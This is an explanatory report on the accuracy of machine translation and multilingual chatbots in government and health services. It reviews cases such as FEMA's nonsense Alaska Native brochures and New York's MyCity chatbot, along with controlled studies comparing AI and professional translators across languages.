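The remains of Typhoon Merbok hit western Alaska in September 2022, destroying homes, fishing camps and hunting gear. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a Californian company, Accent on Languages, to translate instructions on applying for aid into two Alaska Native languages, Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. *Lost in translation* (2023), by KYUK, a public radio station in the region, showed that the translations were nonsense.

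In one Yup'ik document, "State News Desk" was mistranslated as "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain." A passage about the Small Business Administration was mistranslated as an instruction about drawing a line on the ice. In *FEMA's help for Alaska Natives had mistranslations, nonsense*, Thiessen quotes another sentence that began "Your husband is a polar bear, skinny". The linguist Gary Holton, who spent 20 years documenting Alaska Native languages, thought a reader might make out a couple of dates but would not know what they were for.

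At least one Iñupiaq brochure used the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, although Iñupiaq is written in a version of the Latin alphabet. Inuktitut speakers in Canada could not understand the brochure either.

The evidence points to the vendor, although this case sometimes comes up in discussions of machine translation. Holton traced whole phrases in the Yup'ik documents to a collection of folklore from the Russian Far East, published in the Soviet Union in the 1940s. It looks as if someone copied sentences from the collection and passed them off as a translation. Alaska Public Media's *FEMA under investigation after 'unintelligible' Merbok relief information was sent* (2023) found that the company had no record of working in Alaska's indigenous languages. Its chief executive, Caroline Lee, later promised better vetting of translators and a strict code of ethics, which address the conduct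 of people rather than faults in software. Software may have helped produce the brochure, since Microsoft had offered automatic translation into Inuktitut since 2021, but no one has produced evidence that it did. Lee declined to explain how the errors happened.

FEMA was also at fault, because it distributed documents its staff had doubts about. One spokesperson, Tom Kempton, recalled that the Iñupiaq text had looked "hieroglyphic" when it arrived. Kempton could not read Iñupiaq, but anyone could have seen that the script was wrong by comparing the brochure with a page of real Iñupiaq. FEMA still sent material to at least two radio stations and two newspapers, and congressional staff received the faulty Iñupiaq translation at the largest annual gathering of Alaska Natives.

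After those staff complained, FEMA removed the documents from its website and hired a company based in Alaska. FEMA had paid Accent on Languages $27,800 for the translations and says the company returned the money. In January 2023 FEMA said it was no longer working with Accent on Languages, but Alaska Public Media found nearly $480,000 in other FEMA contracts with the company in a federal spending database. That September the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security, citing KYUK's reporting, told FEMA's leaders that it was investigating the agency's dealings with Alaska Native communities.

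Around 10,000 people in the Yukon-Kuskokwim Delta learn Yup'ik before English, and another 3,000 people further north speak Iñupiaq. Fortune (2023) reported that about 1,300 people were approved for assistance, and KYUK calculated that they received roughly $7,600 each. Someone who gave up applying because of the documents could therefore have lost thousands of dollars. The number of people who gave up is unknown, since many residents also read English or could ask a relative who did.

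### Asylum applications

In asylum cases, translation is usually from the applicant's language into English. An official then reads the English and decides whether to believe the applicant. US law allows an immigration judge to doubt someone's credibility because of any inconsistency, even one not central to the claim, so a small translation error can seriously damage the applicant's case.

Taipei Times (2023) reports that a Brazilian man, given the pseudonym Carlos, fled gang activity and spent six months in immigration detention in California, where an AI translation app was used to produce the English version of his application. Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked on the case, described it as "full of insane mistakes". The names of his city and state were wrong, and sentences were "reversed". Zuza believes these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention.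 He left in May 2020, after the two had begun working together. Zuza's explanation is plausible, but Zuza was on his side of the case, and judges refuse release for many reasons.

In 2023, Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, reported on a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan whose claim failed because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but the statement seemed to say that other people were with her. A translator who reviewed the papers found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

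"We" read naturally in the sentence, so an English reader had no reason to suspect the software. The woman could not see the problem without reading English. Someone who knew both languages had to compare the two versions to find it, and this happened only after she had lost.

Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* claims that cases like these are common. The organisation, which provides translators to refugees, reports that mistranslations often create "inconsistencies" that lead to denials. It helps people appeal, submits expert statements about the errors to reverse deportation orders, and is building a system to track such cases. Its staff are well placed to see these failures, although they mostly meet people who already need help, and the organisation has an interest in the use of human translators. Its account is good evidence that the problem recurs, but it does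 not establish what share of machine-translated applications contain a serious error or how many applicants would have been refused anyway.

A government chatbot that translates questions into English would put officials in much the same position as in the cases of Carlos and the Afghan woman, neither of whom was using one. If a man wrote in Pashto that he lives alone and the software produced "we live alone", a caseworker who checked the conversation later would see a household of several people. The caseworker might then conclude that the chatbot had given him the right advice.

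### MyCity's legal advice

New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023 to help business owners with local rules. It used Microsoft's AI services and drew its answers from official business pages. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law.

The chatbot wrongly answered, in clear, confident English, that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. New York City bars most landlords from rejecting tenants because of how they pay, and since 2020 it has required most shops to accept cash.

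New York City added stronger warnings to its chatbot but left it running, and Mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot that would improve with use. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and announced plans to shut it down. Reporters documented its wrong answers but did not identify a landlord or employer who had acted on them.

The Markup's published examples were in English, and no one seems to have published a comparable test in Spanish, Chinese or any of the city's other main languages, so the answers in those languages may have been better or worse. The English results show that accurate translation would not have been enough, because a perfect Spanish version of the advice on tips would still have been illegal advice. The reporters could find the errors because they could read the answers and knew, or could look up, what the law required. To repeat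 the test in Haitian Creole, they would have needed someone who could read Creole and understood New York housing and employment law.

### GCtranslate

GCtranslate is a translation tool for Canada's public servants. It isn't a chatbot and the public cannot use it, but citizens may read text it produced. The federal department that runs it trained it on the Translation Bureau's large collection of English and French texts. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026) announced in June 2026 a staged rollout across government departments, running until March 2027. The tool had already translated more than 300 million words at the time of the announcement.

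MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026), published on 3 November, reported a large number of errors in the tool's first six months. That number alone does not show whether the tool is usually right, because the 300 million words it translated amount to more than 800,000 pages. If only one page in a thousand had a serious error, there would still be over 800 such pages. To find out how reliable the tool is, someone would have to check a random sample of its output.

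The government did foresee errors. Its *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* makes the tool the default for routine internal translation and requires a professional translator to review anything public-facing or otherwise high-impact, but only strongly recommends a review for other text. Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) warns the agency's staff that the tool may make errors and advises them to consult the Translation Bureau when a mistake could affect safety or public services.

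These rules depend on employees recognising which texts matter. An official may translate an internal note about eligibility, decide it is routine, and later paste a sentence from it into a letter to a citizen. A translator who reviews only texts marked as public-facing would never see the note.

There is also far more text to review. In the Canada School of Public Service's *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026), Zepporah Toh, a senior director in the department responsible, said employees were using the tool for everyday material that had never gone to the Translation Bureau. Toh also acknowledged that the team had been asked to move quickly and did not have time for all the usual approval steps. The tool is still better in some ways than the free online translators into which many employees had already been pasting government text, which were less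 secure and had no training in Canadian government vocabulary.

The Translation Bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations. The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026) reports that a federal union objects to the plan. The union points out that more than 90% of federal translation is from English into French, so French speakers would bear most of any loss in quality. The union has an interest in protecting jobs, but this point is hard to dispute. The official languages commissioner, Kelly Burke, accepts that AI can be useful for translation as long as a qualified professional is involved. The government says it will keep enough staff to meet demand.

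French in Canada is about as favourable a case as an agency is likely to find. The developers had decades of professional translations as training data, and many public servants can read both languages. An agency will probably have more trouble with a language that has neither advantage.

### How the errors arose

The cases involve several different kinds of error, and a check that catches one can easily miss another.

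| What went wrong | Example | Who could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense of a word | "Not required" became "not necessary" in Virginia | A bilingual reader who knew the purpose of the page |
| Changed detail | "I" became "we" in an Afghan woman's statement | The applicant, if someone had read the English back to her in Pashto |
| Invented content | Folklore replaced FEMA's instructions in Yup'ik | Any Yup'ik reader |
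| Wrong language or variant | FEMA's Iñupiaq brochure used Inuktitut characters | Anyone who compared it with real Iñupiaq |
| Wrong answer in the original language | MyCity advised that employers could take tips | Someone who knew the law |

The table omits lost negation because none of these cases clearly involved it. In this error, a translation drops a "not", so "do not send original documents" becomes "send original documents". Virginia's translation kept the "not" but used the wrong word after it. The "reversed" sentences in Carlos's application may have had the opposite meaning, but Zuza could equally have been describing their word order. Dropped negatives may be rarer than other errors, or just harder to notice, because the remaining sentence is usually grammatical and sensible.

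Absurd errors are the easiest to find. A Yup'ik reader who read the text about the dog and the curtain knew at once that something was wrong and could look for help elsewhere. Readers had no such sign of the errors in the Afghan woman's statement or on Virginia's page. Since newer systems tend to make their errors in fluent sentences, an agency should expect more subtle errors, such as "I" changed to "we", than obvious nonsense like the skinny polar bears.

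In nearly every case, the text also reached its readers before a competent person had checked it. FEMA's experience shows that the problem is not limited to software. The agency paid a translation company, which would have looked like human translation in any audit of its spending, but no one at the agency could tell whether the work was real. Even under the human-review rule for health care, an agency needs a way to verify that the translator is qualified. FEMA could have shown one page to a second Yup'ik speaker before it released the rest.

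### What these cases can and cannot establish

One good case report is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. After the Virginia case, an agency cannot reasonably assume that Spanish is safe just because it is common and has plenty of training data. Case reports can also trace how an error got past the people responsible, which a test score cannot do. KYUK's reporting, for instance, named an official who had noticed the strange script and identified the places where FEMA sent the documents anyway.

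An agency cannot use these news reports to estimate how often such errors happen, because it would also need to know how many translations were correct, and journalists seldom write about those. If Virginia's website had 2,000 translated sentences, the coverage would look much the same whether one was badly wrong or 200 were wrong and the students noticed only the most striking. The software would have done well by most standards in the first case and very badly in the second.

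The cases also do not show whether machine translation is worse than human translation. The most complete failure here, in Alaska, was probably caused by people. An agency choosing between a machine translation today and a human translation in two weeks would need error rates for both, and only controlled studies can provide them.

These cases are also limited by their age. Carlos's application dates from 2020 at the latest, Virginia's page from 2021 and MyCity's wrong answers from 2024. Translation software and chatbots have improved greatly since then, so a vendor could fairly argue that its current product would not repeat those mistakes. An agency should ask the vendor to demonstrate this in the language concerned, since progress in Spanish is weak evidence of progress in Yup'ik.

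### Why small languages produce few reports

Speakers of small languages probably suffer more of these failures than the public record suggests. One reason is simply the number of readers. Suppose the same error appears on a Spanish page with 10,000 readers and a Haitian Creole page with 100, and each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing it and telling someone who can act. If readers behave independently, the chance that the agency hears about the error at least once is

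Spanish: 1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995

Creole: 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

The agency is almost certain to hear about the Spanish error but has less than a 10% chance of hearing about the equally bad Creole one. These figures are invented, but any low reporting rate gives a similar pattern. A chatbot makes the problem worse because, if it writes a faulty sentence for only one person, the chance of a report is 1 in 1,000 in either language.

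Creole readers may also be less likely to report an error than this calculation assumes. Many cannot compare the text with the English version, and those who could write a complaint in English would have less need for the translation. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights found in an earlier inquiry that language barriers made it harder for victims of anti-Asian hate crimes to report them, and a wrong date on a benefits notice is a much less obvious reason to complain. Asylum seekers and people without legal status have a further reason not to complain, since doing so could draw the authorities' attention to them.

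A reader who is unsure of their written Iñupiaq could easily mistake an error in an official document for their own misunderstanding, particularly if the error is subtler than FEMA's. Tara Sweeney, a former federal official who is Iñupiaq, told KYUK that schools used to beat children for speaking their own languages, and that a generation struggles with fluency as a result.

Even a reader who is sure of an error needs somewhere to report it. The Alaska case became public because KYUK employs a Yup'ik translator, Julia Jimmie, who recognised that the documents were wrong. Few newsrooms have anyone who could do this in Mixteco or Pashto. The Commission also found that agencies keep poor records of the languages people use. If a benefits office lists a Mixteco speaker as a Spanish speaker, it will file any complaint about a bad Mixteco answer under Spanish, or fail to connect it with language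 at all. So an agency that receives 40 complaints about its Spanish chatbot and none about its Creole one has no good reason to think the Creole one is better.

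## Controlled studies of machine translation accuracy

Controlled studies can provide error rates, which news reports cannot. Researchers have both software and a professional translate the same texts, then ask people who read both languages to grade the translations without knowing which is which. Most recent studies come from American hospitals and use discharge instructions, the pages a patient takes home about medicines, warning signs and appointments. These are a reasonable stand-in for benefit letters because readers of both have to do something specific, often by a certain time.

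### How graders score a translation

In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families and divided them into 148 short sections. Professionals and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated the sections into Spanish, Vietnamese, simplified Chinese and Somali. Other translators then graded each translation against the English original. The same person graded both versions of a section, so differences in strictness between graders did not favour either version. Some graders may still have recognised the machine translations by their clumsier wording.

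The graders gave four scores from 1 to 5. Fluency covers grammar and flow, adequacy covers completeness, and meaning covers whether the sense of the original survives. Severity covers how much an error could affect the patient's care, with 1 the most harmful. Martos and colleagues counted severity scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. A translation that told parents to check the position of a "test tube" instead of a feeding tube before each feeding scored 1. "Changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", which scored 2. Translating "lethargy" as "excessive sleeping" scored 4. An agency could write a similar scale for benefits, with a wrong deadline at 1 and an awkward greeting at 5. Graders will not always agree on the scores, especially for fine-grained errors and low-resource languages, as *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found.

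Researchers who want to show that software is "non-inferior" to a professional must first choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. Martos and colleagues chose 0.2 points. To pass, the software had to score less than 0.2 points below the professionals across the whole confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably consistent with the data. In Spanish, the software's average score for meaning was only 0.08 points lower, but the interval ran up to 0.20, so the software narrowly failed. It would have passed easily with a margin of 0.5. An agency that sees "non-inferior" in a vendor's brochure should ask what the margin was.

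### Why back-translation and similarity scores can miss errors

Back-translation and similarity scores are cheaper methods that do not need a bilingual grader. In back-translation, a person or program translates the text back into English, and someone compares the result with the original. A similarity score is a program's estimate of how close two texts are in wording or meaning.

Back-translation can hide an error because the second translator may choose the more sensible reading. For example, Virginia's "la vacuna no es necesaria" ("the vaccine is not necessary") could easily come back as "the vaccine is not required", and the page would pass the check. Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad if the second translator makes a mistake.

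Similarity scores can hide small but dangerous errors in long texts. Suppose a program scores each of 40 sentences from 0 to 1 and averages the results. If 39 sentences are perfect and one reverses an instruction but keeps nearly all its words, that sentence might score 0.8. The average is then (39 + 0.8) ÷ 40 = 0.995, which looks excellent.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, tested how programs that score machine translations respond to errors. These programs compare machine output with a human translation, so the researchers put errors into the human version and checked whether the scores fell, as they should. When the researchers swapped one name for another, two of the simpler programs gave a higher score at least 95% of the time, and even the best did so 23% of the time. The programs did much better with an added or missing "not", raising the score in at most 7% of cases. This evidence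 is indirect because the errors were not in the machine's text, but a program that is poor at detecting changes to names is a bad choice for checking which form or office a letter refers to.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models, using GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 to translate 22 medical documents into eight languages. The translations were then translated back into English and scored for similarity to the originals. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954, and using a different model for the back-translation made almost no difference. This is encouraging, because in a 2024 study ChatGPT and Google Translate made significantly more clinically important errors in Creole than in Spanish. But no bilingual person graded the translations for safety. The low-resource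 languages (Tagalog and Creole) also matched professional translations less closely than the high-resource ones, at 0.837 against 0.879 on another automatic score. The researchers think this mostly reflects different phrasing, which is possible, but someone who reads Creole would have to check the translations to confirm it.

### Early tests of Google Translate and ChatGPT

Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, translated 20 common instructions into seven languages. They recruited 20 native speakers from outside health care and asked them to explain each sentence in English. Google Translate kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 90% in Tagalog, 82.5% in Korean, 81.7% in Chinese, 77.5% in Vietnamese, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. In one Armenian translation, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile"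 in an instruction about what to take for pain. In a Chinese translation, "Coumadin", a blood thinner, became "soybean", so the sentence said that the patient's soybean level was too high.

The Armenian figure is based on two volunteers' judgments of 20 sentences each, and its confidence interval runs from 38% to 71%. The study also did not compare the output with a professional translation, so it cannot show how many of the same sentences a human translator would have got wrong.

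Three years later, Rao, McGee and Seideman's *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* tested both tools on two handouts from a children's urology clinic, 132 sentences in total. ChatGPT-3.5 mistranslated 3.8% of sentences in Spanish, 24.2% in Vietnamese and 35.6% in Russian. Google Translate mistranslated 18.1%, 10.6% and 41.6%. Professional translators labelled each error minor, major or critical. Each language had only one reviewer, so a strict Russian reviewer could explain some of the difference between languages.

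ChatGPT also replaced the last paragraph of one handout with invented text in both the Russian and Vietnamese translations, which Google Translate did not do. A translated handout can therefore be wrong even if every sentence is fluent and medically sensible, because the sentences may not come from the original.

### Recent results against professional translators

Martos and colleagues tested Azure's conventional translation software, partly because the hospital's technology staff feared that a language model would invent text. The table shows the share of translations with at least one clinically impactful error.

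| Language | Sections: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

More than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions had an error that graders thought could affect care. A vendor whose software makes errors can therefore fairly ask how many the agency's current translators make.

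Large language models have done well at translating into Spanish. *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with professional translators on 20 sets of pediatric patient instructions. Three professional medical translators graded both versions. The scores differed by 1.6 points out of 100, within the study's chosen margin of 5, and the graders preferred the GPT-4o version about half the time.

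The same model did much worse in some other languages. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) had 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers grade 20 texts in six languages. GPT-4o was about as good as professionals in Spanish and Bengali, generally somewhat worse in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, its average score for overall quality was 2.4 out of 5, against 3.6 for professionals. The Bengali result was surprising because researchers usually class Bengali as poorly represented online. An agency therefore can't safely predict a model's translation quality from how well a language is thought to be represented online.

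Brewster and colleagues also had professional linguists correct the GPT-4o drafts. The corrected versions scored as well as professional translations or better for overall quality in every language, and took an average of 7.1 minutes each instead of 16.8. The Armenian drafts needed so much correction that they saved little time. GPT-4o was weak in Somali, but the Somali drafts took only 3.9 minutes to edit, and the edited versions scored below the professional translations for adequacy and fluency. The editor may have worked too quickly, so an agency that pays for human review should also check the reviewed text.

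These times also allow a more realistic estimate of the reviewer time that the human-review rule would require in health care. The English texts averaged 75 words, about the length of a short chatbot answer. At 7.1 minutes each, reviewing the 2,000 critical answers a day in the earlier example would take nearly 240 hours, rather than the 100 estimated there.

Studies disagree about Chinese. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) tested 53 real instructions in Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese. GPT-4o and Google Translate were both non-inferior to professional interpreters on all four scores in Chinese, and on everything but fluency in the other two languages. The study's margin of 0.5 points was much looser than the one in Seattle, but this does not explain the disagreement, because the Azure software scored 0.95 points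 below professionals for meaning in Chinese and would have failed either test. The software, the texts and the skill of the humans all differed, and interpreters, who mainly work with speech, may have set a lower standard for written text. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, is closer to the more favourable result. It found at least 90% of sentences accurate in Spanish and Chinese for both ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate, though both tools did less well in Russian.

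Some studies report no harmful errors, but this means little if the sample is small. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, found none in 12 ChatGPT-4 translations (four texts, each translated into Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese). Even if 22% of such translations were harmful, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in 12, since 0.78^12 ≈ 0.05. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 instructions, and reviewers ultimately accepted every translation. By the same reasoning, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. Neither study included a professional translation for comparison.

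For smaller languages, machine translation ranges from somewhat less accurate than human translation to unusable. For Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) reports average medical accuracy of 4.53 out of 5 for human translations of 100 documents and 4.18 for a language model's. Jue, a doctor who ran a small test with interpreters at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, found that ChatGPT and Google Translate produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents a system for 1,600 languages. Its largest improvements over earlier software came in translating into low-resource languages, but most of its translations from Spanish into Tzotzil, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, got the lowest possible score. An agency should not expect better results in Mixteco without testing.

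Software now seems to match professional translators in Spanish for ordinary written instructions, and probably in Portuguese. Results for Chinese and Vietnamese vary by study and product. GPT-4o was still well behind in Somali and Armenian, and the recent good results for Haitian Creole come only from automatic scores. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better, but models released at the same time can also differ. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic*, graders compared translations of five breast-scan reports and rated Gemini highest and ChatGPT lowest.

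### Refugees' questions in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish

In 2025, Respond Crisis Translation and Taraaz, a non-profit that studies technology and human rights, tested language models' own answers rather than their translations. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small questions that refugees might ask about health care, asylum, schools and surveillance. In 655 evaluations, eight linguists compared answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish with the English ones.

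The non-English answers were less accurate and less useful than the English ones for every model, and the gap was widest in Kurdish and Pashto. Some of the Kurdish was complete nonsense. One Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy. In another test, someone with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss said they could not see a doctor because they were undocumented. Every non-English answer listed herbal remedies, while in English Gemini sometimes refused to list them and urged the person to get medical care.

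Respond Crisis Translation has a stake in its conclusion that organisations should fund human translators to review AI output. Its linguists also knew which language each answer was in, so they may have expected the Kurdish answers to be worse. However, the dataset is public, so others can check the grading. Some of the reported errors also take little judgement to recognise, such as sending a political refugee to the embassy of the government they fled.

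A translation study would have missed that answer, because the Farsi may have been perfectly good.

### Is an imperfect translation better than none?

Comparing software with a professional translator assumes that a professional is available. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* notes that hospitals rarely translate discharge instructions in time, and Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received instructions in that language. *Understanding Language Barriers within Patient Portals*, from the Lucile Packard Foundation for Children's Health, describes Spanish-speaking caregivers who relied on translation apps, relatives and even children to read medical messages.

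*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that ad hoc interpreters, meaning relatives and untrained staff, make errors of clinical consequence more often than professionals do. The paper also reports a small test in six languages, in which the researchers played 14 passages of doctors' speech to trained interpreters and read the same passages into Google Translate. The app's version was clinically wrong 33.3% of the time and the interpreters' 4.8%. Neither this test nor the hospital studies above included relatives, so they do not show whether current software is better or worse than a bilingual relative.

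Supporters of machine translation argue that it only has to be better than the help people get now. If the alternative is a letter in English, a Vietnamese version that is right most of the time will inform many people who would otherwise have learned nothing. *Language Translation Apps in Health Care Settings* describes an older study that reached a similar conclusion. It found Google Translate too inaccurate to replace interpreters between English and Mandarin, but possibly useful when no interpreter was available.

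Critics reply that people who receive a letter in English know they cannot read it and may ask for help, whereas people who receive a fluent but wrong translation have no reason to ask. *Beyond translation*, a 2026 review, reports that patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worry about its errors. Reassurance is helpful if the translation is right but dangerous if it is wrong. An agency may also use cheap machine translation as a reason to stop paying for interpreters, in which case the lack of an alternative is the agency's own choice.

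A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Let p be the chance that a translation has no serious error, and q the chance that someone with only the English gets the right information anyway. Count being correctly informed as 1, knowing that you don't know as 0, and being misled as a loss of c. If people rely on whatever translation they are given, it helps on average when

p − c(1 − p) > q

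This example uses p from the section results in Seattle and sets q at 0.3 and c at 1. Spanish gives 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86, well above q, so the translation is far better than nothing. Vietnamese gives 0.59 − 0.41 = 0.18, which is below q, so the English letter is better. If being misled does only half as much harm, Vietnamese rises to about 0.39 and the translation is better. Somali is negative in both cases. The values of q and c are invented, but "better than nothing" cannot be a general rule for every language and kind of message.

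There are also options between a professional translation and none. Taira and colleagues recommend giving patients the English text, having an interpreter read it to them in their own language, and then asking them to repeat the main points. A benefits office could do this by telephone.

An agency that publishes unchecked translations should at least label them. ASTM, a standards organisation, provides labels in its translation standard, F2575. The 2023 edition used "Unedited Machine Translation" and "Bilingually Reviewed Translation". After considerable debate, ASTM's *Revision of F2575-23e2 Standard Practice for Language Translation* proposed replacing these with "Un-Verified Translation" and "Professionally Verified Translation". The proposed terms are clearer, since readers could take "bilingually reviewed" to mean that any employee who speaks the language checked the text. ASTM published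 a newer edition, *Standard Practice for Language Translation*, in November 2025, so a contract that cites the standard should name the edition. The label must also be in the reader's language and should say where to get help from a person.

### From translating a page to holding a conversation

In nearly all the hospital studies, the software only had to translate English text that a clinician had already written. These studies do not test whether a chatbot would understand a question or find the right page.

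The hospital studies also tested translation out of English, while a chatbot has to understand messages that people write in their own language, often with misspellings, regional words or no punctuation. The older study of Google Translate between English and Mandarin is one of the few to test both directions. Accuracy was 72% on only 24 phrases translated into Mandarin and 67% on only 13 translated into English.

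A study that grades one finished text at a time cannot measure how a chatbot's early mistake affects its later answers, or the effect of clarifying questions. If the chatbot misreads "my husband left" as a question about a trip abroad, its next three answers may be fluent and consistent but useless. Unlike a leaflet, however, it can ask "Do you mean that he no longer lives with you?"

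## Tests of chatbot accuracy across languages

Grading a chatbot's replies can reveal misread questions, missed pages and outdated rules as well as bad translation. Researchers usually ask the same questions in two or more languages and grade the replies to each question against the same official answer.

### Asking the same question in two languages

To test a chatbot's answer about renewing food assistance, for example, someone who knows the rules first lists what a complete answer must contain: the form, proof of income and the deadline of the 15th. A tester then asks the same question in English and in Haitian Creole, and graders check both replies against the list. The language gap is the English score minus the Creole score. The test uses matched questions because people who write in Creole may bring harder problems than people who write in English. Comparing their real conversations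 could then show a gap even if the chatbot handled both languages equally well.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a chatbot answers 68 correctly in both English and Creole, 14 only in English, 6 only in Creole and 12 in neither. It scores 82% in English and 74% in Creole, a gap of 8 points. But the result differed by language on 20 questions, and the agency most needs to read the 14 that failed only in Creole. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question on different days. The gap can also narrow because the chatbot gets worse in English, so an agency should ask for both scores as well as the difference.

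A single official answer can be too simple a standard for scoring replies in every language. A good reply in Creole might need to say that the form exists only in English and give the number of an interpreter line. A Creole reply that left out both would still get full marks if it were scored against a list written for English speakers.

### Voting questions in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, used this design before the 2026 US midterm elections. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports on 2,400 answers that ISD collected from six consumer chatbots in June. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five based on false or disputed claims, and asked each chatbot all 20 in English and Spanish. Before grading, they compiled full answers to the ordinary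 questions from official sources. An AI model flagged possible errors, and seven analysts graded the flagged answers by hand.

The chatbots gave accurate and complete answers to 71% of the ordinary questions in English and 55% in Spanish. This is a drop of 16 percentage points, or about 23% of the English score, though the report's summary calls it a 16 percent decline. About two thirds of the drop came from answers that were correct but incomplete or unclear. Outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish.

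The analysts graded an answer incomplete when a voter who followed it might miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. The question "Can I vote by mail?" got a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Literal translation sometimes made answers worse by confusing polling places with county election offices.

The gap between English and Spanish depended heavily on the product. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 64% to 40%. The gap was smaller for questions containing false claims about elections, which the chatbots rejected 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. An agency that tested only how its chatbot handles rumours could therefore miss a large gap in its practical instructions.

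The analysts reread 300 answers side by side from the questions where a chatbot's English and Spanish grades differed most, which makes it less likely that stricter Spanish grading caused the gap. But they asked each question only once. They also chose states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, so the scores are probably lower than a national average. They reached five of the six chatbots through developer connections, not the apps voters use, and ChatGPT has changed since then. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in October that ChatGPT now included voting information compiled with state and local officials, "across languages".

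### Health questions from 2023 to 2026

Health researchers adopted similar tests early. *Better to Ask in English* (2023) put health questions in English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi to GPT-3.5 and MedAlpaca, a model trained for medicine. It checked the answers for correctness and consistency and found significant differences between languages. Both models are now obsolete, so the results are weak evidence of how current products perform, but checking consistency is still useful because someone who asks about a deadline twice and gets two dates can't tell which is right.

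*HealMed* (2026), a more recent study, put the same 1,000 medical questions and tasks into nine languages, and two medical experts checked each translation. On the questions with fixed answers, the five leading commercial models scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages with more digital text. Across all 14 models, average accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

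Two of the freely downloadable models averaged about 65% across the nine languages, but one lost 10 points in the three lower-resource languages and the other lost 27. A vendor's single "multilingual" score would not show this difference, so an agency should ask for the score in each language it serves. Buying a specialised model does not guarantee consistent accuracy across languages, as the three medical models lost between 14 and 21 points.

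### What people actually type

Most multilingual tests translate their questions from English, and a poor translation can make a question harder. *HealMed* reports that after experts corrected machine-translated questions, scores in Thai, Swahili and Zulu moved by an average of 4 to 6 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. A five-point gap between a chatbot's English and Zulu scores could therefore be due entirely to the translation.

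Good translations cause a different problem because they are tidier than real messages. A translator might begin the woman's question "Mwen resevwa yon lèt sou renouvèlman asistans alimantè mwen." She is more likely to type something like "m resevwa yon let pou food stamp mwen kisa poum voye e kile", with no accents or punctuation, two words run together and the English name of the programme in the middle. "Lèt" also means "milk" in Creole, so a message about food aid is especially easy to misread.

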